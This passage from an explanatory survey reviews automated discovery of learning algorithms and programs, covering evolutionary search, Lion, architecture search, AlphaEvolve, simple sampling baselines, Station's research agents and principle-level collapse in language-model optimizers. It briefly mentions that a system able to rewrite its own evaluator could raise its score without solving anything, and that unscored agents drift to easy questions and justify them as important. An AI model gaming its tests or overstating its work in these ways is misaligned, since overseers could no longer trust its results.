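They then removed that help and ran the search on 10,000 processors, using pairs of image categories as tasks. At the speeds they report, five days of searching covers more than 8 trillion programs, including duplicates. The best evolved algorithm classified 84.06% of test images correctly, compared with 82.22% for a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. It used several techniques that researchers already knew, such as adding noise to inputs and combining weights from different stages of training.

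A two-layer network is a weak baseline, and the search space made it hard to do much better. It couldn't express convolutions, and evolution would have had to discover each layer of a deeper network separately. People also had to disentangle the winning programs by hand before they could tune them for new tasks, because a constant that happened to suit the original task might be hidden in an unrelated calculation.

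Later work searched for one part of the learning algorithm at a time. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, and the usual choice for large models is one called Adam. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, used a program search to find a simpler one, Lion. It works in two steps:

1. For each weight, mix the current gradient with a running average of earlier ones.
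2. Ignore the size of the result and look only at its sign. Move the weight by a fixed amount in the opposite direction.

So if two weights have mixed gradients of 0.001 and −5, Lion lowers the first and raises the second by the same amount. Adam keeps a second running average, which tracks the squared gradients, and uses it to scale each step. Lion doesn't need this average, and *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) lists the memory saved as one of Lion's main advantages.

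Chen and colleagues report that Lion reduced the computation needed to train one kind of image classifier by up to a factor of five, and image generators by up to a factor of 2.3. On language models, it performed similarly to Adam or somewhat better. They also found cases where the gains were small or not statistically significant. Google uses Lion in a system that predicts clicks on search advertisements, so the search produced something worth adopting. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) points out that whether such a rule still helps at the scale of a large language model depends on how well the search tasks resemble that setting.

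The results are stronger for reinforcement learning. In 2025 Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a learning rule in the form of a neural network that determines how an agent updates its behaviour and predictions. They trained it on the experience of many agents in many simulated environments. The rule beat every existing one on Atari games. It also beat several leading rules on benchmarks not used in its training, which makes it a good example of a discovery that carries over to new tasks. However, the search relied on gradient descent, so it provides little evidence about evolution.

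### Language models as designers

A language model can propose changes that make sense, which random edits rarely do. In July 2025 a group in China presented ASI-Arch, in which language models suggest new architectures, write the code, run the training and study the results. The group reported 106 record-setting designs from 1,773 experiments and 20,000 GPU-hours, and called this an "AlphaGo moment". All of the designs were versions of linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation and that people had already invented. The tested models had at most a few hundred million weights, so the experiments don't show whether the designs would work as well at the size of a leading language model. Choosing winners from so many noisy trials also tends to exaggerate their advantage, because some designs win by luck.

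*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, September 2026) applied the approach to optimisers that look for the lowest point of mathematical test functions rather than train neural networks. Each optimiser is an evolutionary algorithm that a small neural network adjusts as it runs. One language-model agent edits the optimiser's code, and another edits the instructions that both agents follow. After each edit, the system trains the new optimiser briefly and measures how much of the possible improvement it achieves. An optimiser that starts at a value of 100 and reaches 10, on a function whose minimum is 0, scores 0.9.

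Yu and colleagues claim a "121.7%" performance improvement over the best existing methods on ordinary test functions after 100 rounds. No score can exceed 1, so an increase that large is possible only if those methods scored below about 0.45. The figure may instead mean 1.217 times their score, a gain of about 22%.

Yu and colleagues' search starts with much more than AutoML-Zero's did, although they say that their optimisers evolve "from zero". It begins with a simple optimiser that already works, and its edits come from a language model trained on a great deal of human research on optimisation. This is a sensible way to avoid trillions of useless programs, but it makes it difficult to tell how much of the result came from the search and how much from the model's training.

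### Where the large gains came from

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms reduced the computation needed to train a language model to a given quality by a factor of about 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which changes were responsible.

The researchers first removed individual improvements, such as newer activation functions, from a small transformer and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced computation by less than a factor of two, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching to the transformer, gave a prediction that the modern network would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard recurrent network, but the measured figure was 7.9 times.

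The transformer's lead over the LSTM also grew with the amount of computation. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the training runs of 2023, they could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the smaller changes they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

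(The gains multiply, so the shares are on a logarithmic scale, where a hundredfold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one.)

The 352 figure is uncertain. It comes from models with fewer than 30 million weights, while the largest runs it is applied to used about a million times as much computation. Nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale as carefully as transformers, and better tuning might shrink the gap. The experiments also left out improvements in training data, which could explain part of the remaining difference from Ho's estimate. But even if the true figure were 50, the transformer would still be the largest single item by far.

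People designed the transformer and worked out the balance between model size and data. Primer's factor-of-two gain over a strong baseline is about as good as the best of the smaller changes. So automated search has matched researchers' ordinary refinements, but it has not produced anything comparable to the transformer.

Architecture search did not discover the transformer partly because early search spaces did not include it. According to So and colleagues, searches for language architectures before the Evolved Transformer had always looked for better recurrent networks. When a later search space did include the transformer, evolution from a random start still couldn't reach designs of that quality. Human researchers reached it in stages. Attention became popular in 2014 as an addition to recurrent networks, and three years later the transformer's designers removed the recurrence and kept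 the attention. A search could in principle follow the same route, but its space would have to contain both kinds of network and the designs in between.

The comparison is also a little unfair to search. Thousands of researchers spent years on language models, and most of their ideas failed too, while the searches described here ran for days or weeks. Search has not yet found a design as important as the transformer, but these results don't show that it can't.

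### Why small tests mislead the search

A search has to try many candidates, so it has to test each one with little compute. Training the largest Primer model once took about 71,800 chip-hours. Testing all 25,000 candidates at that size would have taken about 200,000 chip-years. The Primer search instead tested candidates as models of about 35 million weights, taking an average of 1.1 hours for each.

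Some changes that win such tests lose their advantage in larger models or on other tasks. The Primer search also found that making certain layers much wider helped dramatically at 35 million weights, but the benefit faded in larger models, so the final design omits this change. Primer's two main changes still helped in larger models, but when So and colleagues tried them on a different task, filling in missing words, the changes did no better than existing improvements.

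Short training runs are misleading in a similar way. Li and Talwalkar compared four image networks that DARTS had found. The best one after 100 passes through the data was the worst after 600, and the best after 600 had been third after 100. When searching for the Evolved Transformer, David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le could find no substitute task that needed little compute and predicted the final results well enough. They gave every candidate a little training and continued only with those that beat the average. This worked better than training fewer candidates fully, but they acknowledge that it can discard designs that become good only with more training.

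The designs that a small test wrongly rejects may matter more than the ones it wrongly accepts. Suppose a new architecture is half as efficient as the old one at 10^16 operations, but its relative efficiency doubles each time the computation grows tenfold. It breaks even at 10^17 operations and is 32 times as efficient at 10^22. A search that tests everything at 10^16 will discard it. The small test then gives a deceptive score, like distance to the goal in the maze, and better exploration won't help unless the score changes. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that such algorithms may exist.

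A search that relied on small tests would have greatly undervalued the transformer but might well have selected it anyway. Even in small experiments, the modern transformer was ahead of the LSTM by a factor of 7.9 at a lenient quality target and 29 at a stricter one. Human researchers have also been misled by small-scale results. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended enlarging models much faster than their training data, partly because they had drawn their conclusions from small models. Their advice and the better advice that came later give similar results at small scale, but the difference grows with model size.

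One remedy is to train each candidate at several sizes and favour those whose advantage grows. Gundlach and colleagues did this for two known designs, and models of under 30 million weights were enough to show the transformer's advantage growing with size. But they had to tune the learning rate for each type of network across sizes, which would take a lot of compute to repeat for thousands of unfamiliar designs. Small errors in measuring the trend also lead to large errors in predictions for much bigger models. In the example above, if the search measured the growth per tenfold increase as 1.5 instead of 2, it would predict an advantage of 5.7 at 10^22 operations, when the true figure is 32.

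## AlphaEvolve and the evolution of programs by language models

In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models rewrite programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. Researchers call this method code evolution. AlphaEvolve is designed for problems whose solutions can be checked directly, as some in mathematics and programming can. For example, a program can check in a fraction of a second whether a proposed arrangement of 26 circles fits into a square without overlaps. In the search for a neural network, a small test can mislead because it doesn't show how a design will perform at full size.

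### How the loop works

The user supplies two programs, as Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve*. One is the evaluator, which runs a candidate and returns its score or scores. The other is a starting program, with marks around the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. It has to run, but it can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number. AlphaEvolve then works like this:

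1. Pick a parent program from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. Put them into a prompt with their scores, some instructions and any background the user has provided, such as equations or a research paper.
3. Ask a language model to improve the parent. It usually answers with pieces of code to find and pieces to put in their place.
4. Make the changes and run the new program through the evaluator.
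5. Store the program and its scores in the database, and go back to step 1.

AlphaEvolve uses two models from Google's Gemini family, a fast one that produces many ideas and a slower, more capable one that occasionally produces better ones. Its program database uses ideas from MAP-Elites and also keeps separate subpopulations, so later prompts can include programs other than the current best.

AlphaEvolve's forerunner was FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines, needed millions of outputs from a small language model, and didn't benefit from larger models. AlphaEvolve edits whole files of up to several hundred lines, needs only thousands of outputs, and gets better results with better models.

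On many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for the answer, rather than evolving the answer itself. Each program receives the best construction found so far and has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. There are therefore two searches, one over programs and one that each program carries out over numbers or graphs. Early programs tend to make large gains from a poor start, and later ones specialise in fine adjustments.

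### How a model's edits differ from random mutation

Suppose a variable appears in six places in a program, and an improvement requires replacing it in all six. Replacing only some of them makes the program crash. For random edits, this is a valley like the one in the Jump function, with a gap of six. A language model will normally change all six places in one edit, because it has learned from a large amount of code which parts of a program must match. AutoML-Zero, which relied on random edits, had to search through trillions of programs.

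The language model puts programs that resemble what people write within one step of each other, but fitness valleys remain. A program built on an idea that nobody has written about may be as hard to reach as before, and the search can stall on a plateau if the model keeps proposing the same few ideas.

AlphaEvolve also still needs many steps. Its best-known result, a faster way to multiply matrices, took 15 successive changes to a standard gradient-descent program. Several of those changes help the program escape local optima in the numbers it adjusts. One adds random noise that shrinks to zero by the end of the run, much like the cooling in simulated annealing. Another occasionally replaces values with random ones. These techniques are old, but AlphaEvolve's search over programs combined them in a way that helped the program find better numbers.

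### Mathematical results that others can check

The standard method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices uses 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. The saving grows when the method is applied repeatedly to the blocks of larger matrices. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, it takes 48^5 multiplications instead of Strassen's 49^5, about 10% fewer.

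Google DeepMind's claim that this was the first improvement in 56 years is true only in a narrow sense. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but those can't be nested to multiply larger matrices. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, had reached 47, but only for binary arithmetic. AlphaEvolve also improved the record for 13 other matrix sizes, though in some cases only after the researchers had added their own ideas to the starting program.

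The scoring helps to explain why the search didn't stall at 49. The evaluator ran each program from many random starting points and recorded both the lowest number of multiplications and how often the program reached it. Among programs whose best result was 49, those that reached it more often scored higher. The search could therefore favor more reliable programs before any had beaten 49, which it couldn't have done if the score had counted only multiplications.

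Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them, many of which may have no better solution, and beat it on about 20%. Most of the gains they list are small. On a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, AlphaEvolve lowered the bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. It also improved a result on the kissing number, the largest number of non-overlapping balls that can touch a central ball of the same size. The exact number in eleven dimensions is unknown, but AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 balls, where the previous best had 592.

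Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, applied AlphaEvolve to Ramsey numbers. R(r, s) is the smallest number of party guests that guarantees either r people who all know one another or s people who are all strangers. An example of a party of n guests with neither group proves that R(r, s) is at least n + 1. AlphaEvolve raised the best known lower bound for nine of these numbers. Five bounds rose by one, including the bound for R(3, 13), which went from 60 to 61, and the other four rose by between three and six. The researchers published the graphs that represent these parties, so other mathematicians can check the bounds themselves.

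Nagda and colleagues designed the score themselves. A program earns a point for each guest at its largest valid party, and the points double if that party equals the record and quadruple if it beats the record. The program may also submit a larger party that breaks the rules, and it gets up to half a point more if that party contains few forbidden groups. The bonus rewards programs that are close to the next size but haven't reached it.

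The same loop and scoring rule worked for 28 Ramsey numbers R(r, s), which had previously required many specially written searches. However, each program it produced works for its own pair of r and s, and success does not seem to carry over to other pairs, even in long runs. Many of the programs start from highly symmetric graphs that mathematicians had already used for this purpose. For the two smallest cases, the language model reproduced the known answer.

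### What Google DeepMind reports about practical use

Outsiders can't check the company's commercial claims in the same way. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the post that announced the system, says that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources and had been in use for over a year. It also says that another program made one matrix-multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If both figures are right, this routine accounts for roughly 5% of the training time. Saving 1% is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but halving the training time would take about 70 such savings in a row.

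Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a May post about the system's first year, lists many more uses. Google's engineers now regularly use AlphaEvolve to help design the company's AI chips. It found better rules for managing a memory cache in two days, a task that had previously taken people months, and reduced unnecessary writing of data in Spanner, a Google database, by 20%. In DNA sequencing, it helped cut one kind of error by 30%. Among customers, the payments company Klarna reports doubling the training speed of one of its largest models, and FM Logistic reports improving its delivery routes by 10.4%.

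The post doesn't describe methods, costs or failures, and how impressive a gain is depends on the baseline. For example, AlphaEvolve raised the share of power-grid problems for which a neural network finds a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. That could mean the search was excellent or the original network was poor. Still, companies don't usually build a program into their chips unless it works, so the general claim that AlphaEvolve finds useful engineering improvements is credible.

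### Simple sampling on an equal budget

None of these successes shows that evolution was necessary. A capable language model might have found the same programs if someone had simply asked it often enough. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this possibility. Because AlphaEvolve is closed, they used ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same type from the company Sakana AI. (Risi works at Sakana AI and Gideoni was an intern there for part of the project, so they had little motive to make it look bad.)

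ShinkaEvolve was compared with two much simpler methods. Random sampling repeatedly gives a model the same prompt and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran without errors, asks for another batch, and repeats this for a few rounds. Sequential sampling uses scores only to pick the final program, so it has no equivalent of natural selection.

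Each method had $20 to spend on each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with the same prompts and models from the same family. Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine, and random sampling did so on four. These are some of the results:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
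| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so some of these results may be due to chance. But both simple methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten other difficult optimisation tasks, where each method could write 50 programs per task. One explanation they consider is that ShinkaEvolve builds every program on earlier ones and so gets stuck in poor directions, while random sampling starts afresh each time. Restarts have the same advantage over a single hill climb.

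AlphaEvolve stayed well ahead of the simple methods on a few problems, above all the kissing number. It found an arrangement of 593 balls, while the simple methods reached only 438, far below the 592 that mathematicians already had. Language models tend to build an arrangement directly instead of extending a known one, and $20 worth of attempts didn't overcome this. Google hasn't said what AlphaEvolve's runs cost, but Gideoni and colleagues think it was probably much more than $20. AlphaEvolve also had more expert knowledge in its prompts, so the gap could be due to the evolutionary loop, the money or the knowledge.

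They expect their findings to hold at larger budgets, and cite a later study in which a very simple loop competed with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems, with hundreds of dollars spent per experiment. That study supports their expectation but doesn't settle whether it holds for problems like the kissing number, where a good answer may take a long series of improvements. Sampling that never builds on its best results should do worst on such problems.

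### Changing the formulation of a problem

On the uncertainty inequality, a problem in mathematical analysis, AlphaEvolve improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all the cheaper methods also reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions and optimise them more easily. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. The new formulation lowered the bound about 20 times as much as search had within the old one.

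The search was clearly stuck here because of its search space. All the methods had probably come close to the best value available in the original space, and a better algorithm would have gained almost nothing. People had to change the space, and after they did, even random sampling found the better bound.

Human knowledge also enters through the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for packing circles suggests putting larger circles near the centre and names a software package for optimising the radii. ShinkaEvolve found its best known packing in all three runs with these hints, and in one of three runs with a bare description of the problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), in which Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, likewise reports that a good formulation or a mention of the right theorem can determine whether the search improves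 a bound or gets stuck.

The amount of human work AlphaEvolve requires varies a great deal. Google DeepMind says most of its early mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, describes many months of effort to find constraints and scoring rules that would lead the system to valid solutions. The experts often discovered what they should have asked for only after seeing what the system did.

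A language model could also propose new formulations of the problem, but it had no opportunity to in these experiments because the formulation is part of the evaluator, which the loop does not change. This rule is sensible because a system that can rewrite its own test can raise its score without solving anything. It also means that code evolution, as mostly used so far, can escape local optima among programs but cannot change the problem's formulation.

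### Lucky scores in the search for scaffolds

Unlike a circle packing, which gets the same score every time, a scaffold (the prompts, tools and control code around a language model) can get a different score on each run because the model's answers vary. Suppose 50 scaffolds would all answer 40% of questions correctly in the long run, and a search tests each of them once on 100 questions. The luckiest will score about 51%, and the search will select it as a big improvement.

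Gideoni and colleagues found something like this in practice. They used ShinkaEvolve, random sampling and another system, ADAS, to design scaffolds for a small model that answers questions from a mathematics competition. The search selected scaffolds on the 2024 questions, and the researchers tested the selected scaffolds on the 2025 questions. Accuracy fell by more than 10% for every search method, but by only about 5% for majority voting, a hand-written rule in which the model answers each question five or ten times and the most common answer is used. The 2025 questions were probably somewhat harder, but that can't explain why accuracy fell more for the search methods.

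On the new questions, every scaffold from the automated searches did worse than majority voting. When the researchers repeated the tests ten times, ShinkaEvolve's apparent difference from random sampling disappeared. Its scaffold had a 49% chance of beating the one from random sampling on any run.

Real and colleagues had dealt with the same problem in architecture search by removing the oldest networks, so that a network with a lucky score couldn't stay in the population for long. Gideoni and colleagues propose giving every scaffold a quick test, then retesting the best 20% or so with more repetitions before choosing one. With this change and a better way of comparing noisy scores, random sampling found a scaffold that also did well on new questions. It was about as good as majority voting with ten answers, which takes only a few lines of code.

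### Records since AlphaEvolve

Open-source systems have matched many of AlphaEvolve's published results. *CodeEvolve* (2025), for example, equals or beats them on five of nine problems. With matched budgets, it also outperforms both of the open systems ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on six of nine. Many of these systems report a score for packing 26 circles, and the best scores now differ only in the fifth or sixth decimal place.

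Even these tiny differences may come from the evaluators' rules rather than from better packings. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve's evaluator allows no overlap between circles, while OpenEvolve's allows an overlap of one millionth. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports a total radius of 2.635999 under the looser rule, and *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) lists 2.635983 for a later version of AlphaEvolve. The looser rule lets each of the 26 radii grow by half a millionth and makes the square effectively a millionth wider. Together these add 0.000016 to the total, which accounts for the whole difference. The two systems may well have found the same packing, which is either the best possible or a local optimum that neither can escape.

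*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, September 2026) reports ten new records for packing between 101 and 114 circles. The packings have total radii 2.4% to 5.4% larger than the previous records, and the website that keeps the records accepted them. Sander, an individual researcher, used about 400 lines of code, one language model and a home computer, at a total cost of $27.72. This seems to show that an individual can now do what recently took a large laboratory.

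But Sander's own log shows that the starting program had beaten all ten records before the language model changed anything. That program accounts for more than three-quarters of the total gain. The first five rounds of evolution cost $4.96 and improved the combined total for all twelve problems by about 1%. The remaining nine rounds cost $22.76 and added almost nothing. The old records were also weak. The one for 102 circles was lower than the one for 101, so someone could have beaten it by adding a tiny circle to a gap in the 101-circle packing. On the two much-studied problems in the set, with 26 and 32 circles, the system matched the records or came within a millionth of them, but didn't break either.

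The kissing number is a better example of progress after a search had stopped. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents post solutions and discuss them. Agents there raised AlphaEvolve's 593 to 594, and the researchers then had agents extend that arrangement to 604. About a third of the agents' discussion concerned how to read a long list of coordinates as a geometric structure, such as a lattice. AlphaEvolve had therefore stopped well short of what agents that could also reason about a solution's structure achieved. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) reports that another autonomous system found new lower bounds in nineteen dimensions through a series of separate structural discoveries.

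### Station and research without a score

All of these systems need an evaluator, but most scientific questions don't have one. *The Station* (Chung and Du, 2025) introduced an environment in which AI agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and read one another's papers, with no central coordinator. Its early tasks still had explicit scores, but Du and Chung removed them in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026).

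Researchers tested Station on the main questions from three recent machine learning papers, withholding the findings and cutting off internet access. One question was whether an agent trained by reinforcement learning to push boxes around a puzzle forms internal plans. Six AI agents worked on each question, and another model then counted how many of the paper's ten or so findings appeared in their final report with evidence. Station recovered 62.7% of the findings on average. OpenAI's multi-agent coding system recovered 15.4% with the same amount of experiment time, and AI Scientist-v2 recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%, depending on the language model it used.

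Without a score, agents tend to drift toward easy questions and then justify them as important. Du and Chung therefore added a supervisor agent that keeps the others on their chosen direction for a minimum period, and regular pauses for them to reconsider whether a human researcher would find the work worthwhile. When the researchers removed both from the box-pushing task, recovery fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. Persistence seems to matter here for the same reason archives do in a maze, because a promising direction may produce nothing impressive for a while.

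Some of the answers may have come from training data, since the box-pushing paper appeared at a conference in 2025 and models released in 2026 could have been trained on it. This can't explain Station's lead, though, because the rival systems ran on the same or closely related models and recovered at most 19.2% of the paper's findings.

People also chose all three questions, knowing that each had led to an interesting paper. The agents did worse when the task left more to them. They recovered only 41.9% of the findings in a study of memory in recurrent networks, for which they had to train the networks themselves. They often focused on improving the networks' memory and neglected to explain how the networks forget, which was much of what the original researchers had discovered.

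## Where language-model-driven search gets stuck

Systems that evolve programs with a language model often improve quickly and then stall with much of their budget unspent. Sometimes they have found the best solution available, but they can also stall because they keep reworking the few design ideas behind their early gains, even though better results remain attainable. *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (Ran, Jia and colleagues, 2026) calls this second kind of stall principle-level collapse and measures how often it happens.

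### Candidates and principles

A principle is the design idea that a family of candidates shares, whether they are programs or molecules.

The clearest example comes from GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the chips that run AI models. To write its next word, a language model has to read stored data about all the earlier words. One kernel might pad this data to a standard length and process it in one big matrix multiplication. Another might split it into blocks, process them in parallel and merge the partial results. These are two different principles, and a system can write dozens of kernels based on either one that differ only in details such as block size.

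Ran and colleagues treat each new candidate as the result of two random draws, one of a principle and one of a candidate that follows it:

P(candidate) = Σ P(principle) × P(candidate | principle)

The sum runs over all principles, and the probabilities depend on what the search has tried so far. In a principle-level collapse, nearly all the probability is concentrated on a few principles, but the search can still look active because the candidates can keep changing, whereas they stop changing at an ordinary local optimum. For example, when GPT-4o (an older OpenAI model) designed molecules, 83% of its proposals were not repeats, yet in all five runs the ten best molecules shared a single core structure.

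### Diagnosing a collapse

Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, so Ran and colleagues look for three signs. For kernels, they are:

- a gap to a known solution, which means that the best kernel takes at least twice as long as an expert's kernel on the same chip;
- narrowing, which means that the ten fastest kernels use at most two principles, by the weighted count below;
- a long plateau, which means that the search still has at least 30% of its budget but closes no more than 10% of the remaining gap to the expert.

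A run with all three signs is strong evidence of collapse, while one with the gap and only one other sign is usually limited evidence. Without the gap, collapse is not established, because the search may instead have found a good solution.

The weighted count is called the effective count, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each principle's share of the candidates. If 50 candidates are split evenly between two principles, the effective count is exactly 2. If 49 follow one principle and one follows the other, the shares are 0.98 and 0.02, so −Σ p ln p is 0.020 + 0.078 = 0.098 and the effective count is exp(0.098), or about 1.1. An ordinary count would give 2 in both cases, even though the second search barely uses one of its principles.

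### How often searches collapsed

Ran and colleagues tested four systems that search with language models, including ExLLM, which Ran had helped to develop. Besides writing kernels, the systems designed molecules with five desired properties and chose five members of a 217-member network whose average state tracks that of the whole network. Of the 161 runs that could be assessed, 78.3% showed at least limited support for collapse, and 55.3% showed strong support. (The kernel figures below follow from these totals.)

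| Task | Runs | Strong support | Limited support | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 40 | 23 | 13 | 4 |
| Network members | 25 | 13 | 6 | 6 |
| GPU kernels | 96 | 53 | 18 | 25 |

Eighty of the kernel runs used ExLLM with one of four recent language models. In 64 of them, the search ended with at most two effective principles and a kernel at least twice as slow as the expert's. In 48 of those, the search had also reached a long plateau. All three signs appeared in 17 of the 20 runs with GPT-5.4, but in only six of those with Claude Sonnet 5. On one attention task, Sonnet's best kernels took on average 24% less time than the expert's, while GPT-5.4's took 28 times as long.

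Narrowing alone doesn't distinguish failure from success, because a search should also converge when it finds a good idea. Of the 80 runs, 79 narrowed to at most two effective principles, including 15 that came within a factor of two of the expert or beat it. Searches also narrowed and did well on two control tasks. The first was to choose four members of a network of 62 dolphins, which is small enough for a computer to check all 557,845 possible groups. The searches' average errors were within about 5% of the lowest possible. The second was a simple kernel called RMSNorm, for which all 25 ExLLM runs produced code that took less than half the expert's time. All but one of those runs had narrowed to at most two principles.

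This also means the counts can't show that narrowing caused the slow kernels. GPT-5.4 may have been unable to write a much faster kernel under any principle.

### How reliable the diagnosis is

Ran and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves, and some runs fell just on one side of them. They also tested other thresholds. With the original ones, 49 of 82 ExLLM kernel runs, now including a few with GPT-4o, showed all three signs. Requiring half the budget to remain at the plateau lowers this to 36, and requiring only a fifth raises it to 55. Changing the limit on the effective count to 1.5 or 3 gives 47 or 50. The headline percentages are therefore rough, but the pattern doesn't depend on one particular threshold.

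Only the dolphin network's reference solution has been proved optimal. The others still show that the search could have improved, because they are better than what it found. The molecular reference is the best molecule from 100 earlier runs of ExLLM itself, so the method can reach it at least occasionally. The gap shows that a single run tends to get stuck, but restarting might be a reasonable remedy. The study doesn't test how well restarting would work on an equal budget.

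The effective count also depends on how one sorts candidates into principles. Ran and colleagues sort molecules by core structure, which can miss a collapse onto one strategy. The final molecules from PiEvo, another of the systems, had about 31 effective cores on average, but in one run about 90% of the last 1,000 attempts followed the same strategy of building molecules around large rings. That run stopped improving after about a quarter of its budget, at a score of 3.9 out of 5, compared with 4.7 for the best known molecule. PiEvo keeps an explicit list of principles and revises it when results differ from its predictions, but this didn't help much because the results of a predictably bad strategy match the predictions.

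### Why good ideas with weak first versions get dropped

Suppose a search has spent 50 rounds tuning a kernel that now takes 10 milliseconds. A new principle could get the time down to 3 milliseconds after 30 rounds of tuning, but its first version takes 20, so its early versions form a fitness valley between the two principles. The evaluator compares a tuned version of the old principle with an untuned version of the new one. If the search picks parents mainly by score, the untuned version will have few or no descendants, and the new principle won't get the 30 rounds it needs.

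The kernel runs fit this explanation. Ran and colleagues found 186 cases in which a new principle appeared after a run had started, and counted how many more kernels the search wrote using it:

| First kernel under the new principle | Cases | Median number of later kernels | Never tried again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than the best so far | 73 | 59 | 3% |
| Up to twice as slow | 69 | 5 | 23% |
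| More than twice as slow | 44 | 1 | 36% |

The pattern is almost the same among principles that appeared with at least 50 attempts left, so the late arrival of weak principles does not fully explain it.

Dropping most weak ideas is sensible because many of them are bad, but some good ideas also start out slow. The expert's principle appeared in 18 of these cases, and in 16 of them its first kernel was slower than the best so far. In 11 of the 18, it went on to produce the fastest kernel of the run. One of Claude Sonnet 5's first attempts at the principle was about four times slower than the current best, but 63 kernels later it had a version that took a third less time than the expert's kernel. A DeepSeek run started with a version about twice as slow as its best, wrote one more kernel and gave up on the principle while still almost 11 times slower than the expert.

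Ran and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. The model may have persisted where it was already better at carrying out the idea, and 16 of the 18 cases came from Sonnet. A quality-diversity archive could protect rough drafts from competing with polished programs, but only if it sorts programs by their underlying principle. Most current systems don't keep such an archive.

### Narrowing without selection

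Selection by score can't be the only cause of narrowing, because language models can keep returning to programs they have already written even without it. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model repeatedly changed a program for 300 steps, each time starting from the previous result. Every valid change was accepted, whether or not it improved the program.

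The programs control an agent on a grid and are written in a language with 17 building blocks. A typical program turns the agent left if there is a wall ahead and otherwise moves it forward. Gurkan and colleagues also recorded each program's skeleton, which keeps the arrangement of "if" and "while" instructions but ignores details such as whether the agent turns left or right.

The experiment combined 50 wordings of the instruction with three starting programs, for a total of 150 chains of changes. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different skeletons in 300 steps, so over 93% of its changes led back to a skeleton that had already appeared. Some chains ended up alternating between two programs. Classical random mutation, which replaces a randomly chosen part of the program with random code, produced about 143 different skeletons per chain. It returned to old skeletons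 about half the time but kept finding new ones.

The number of skeletons depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. When asked for "a small mutation", the model averaged 1.7 skeletons per chain over 30 chains. When asked for "exploratory modifications", it averaged 140, about as many as random mutation. The first result is partly due to the model following the instruction to make small changes, but other instructions with very similar wording had quite different effects, so it is hard to predict which wording will work.

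Most of these tests used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small model. Gurkan and colleagues also tried six other models or settings, with one chain for each of four prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as one skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini produced up to 225 when allowed to reason before answering. These results may not carry over to larger models or to ordinary programming languages, which are far more common in models' training data. The experiment also measured only structure, and most of the structures that random mutation finds are probably useless. But the experiment shows that a model can narrow a search before any score influences it.

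### Tests of more varied proposals

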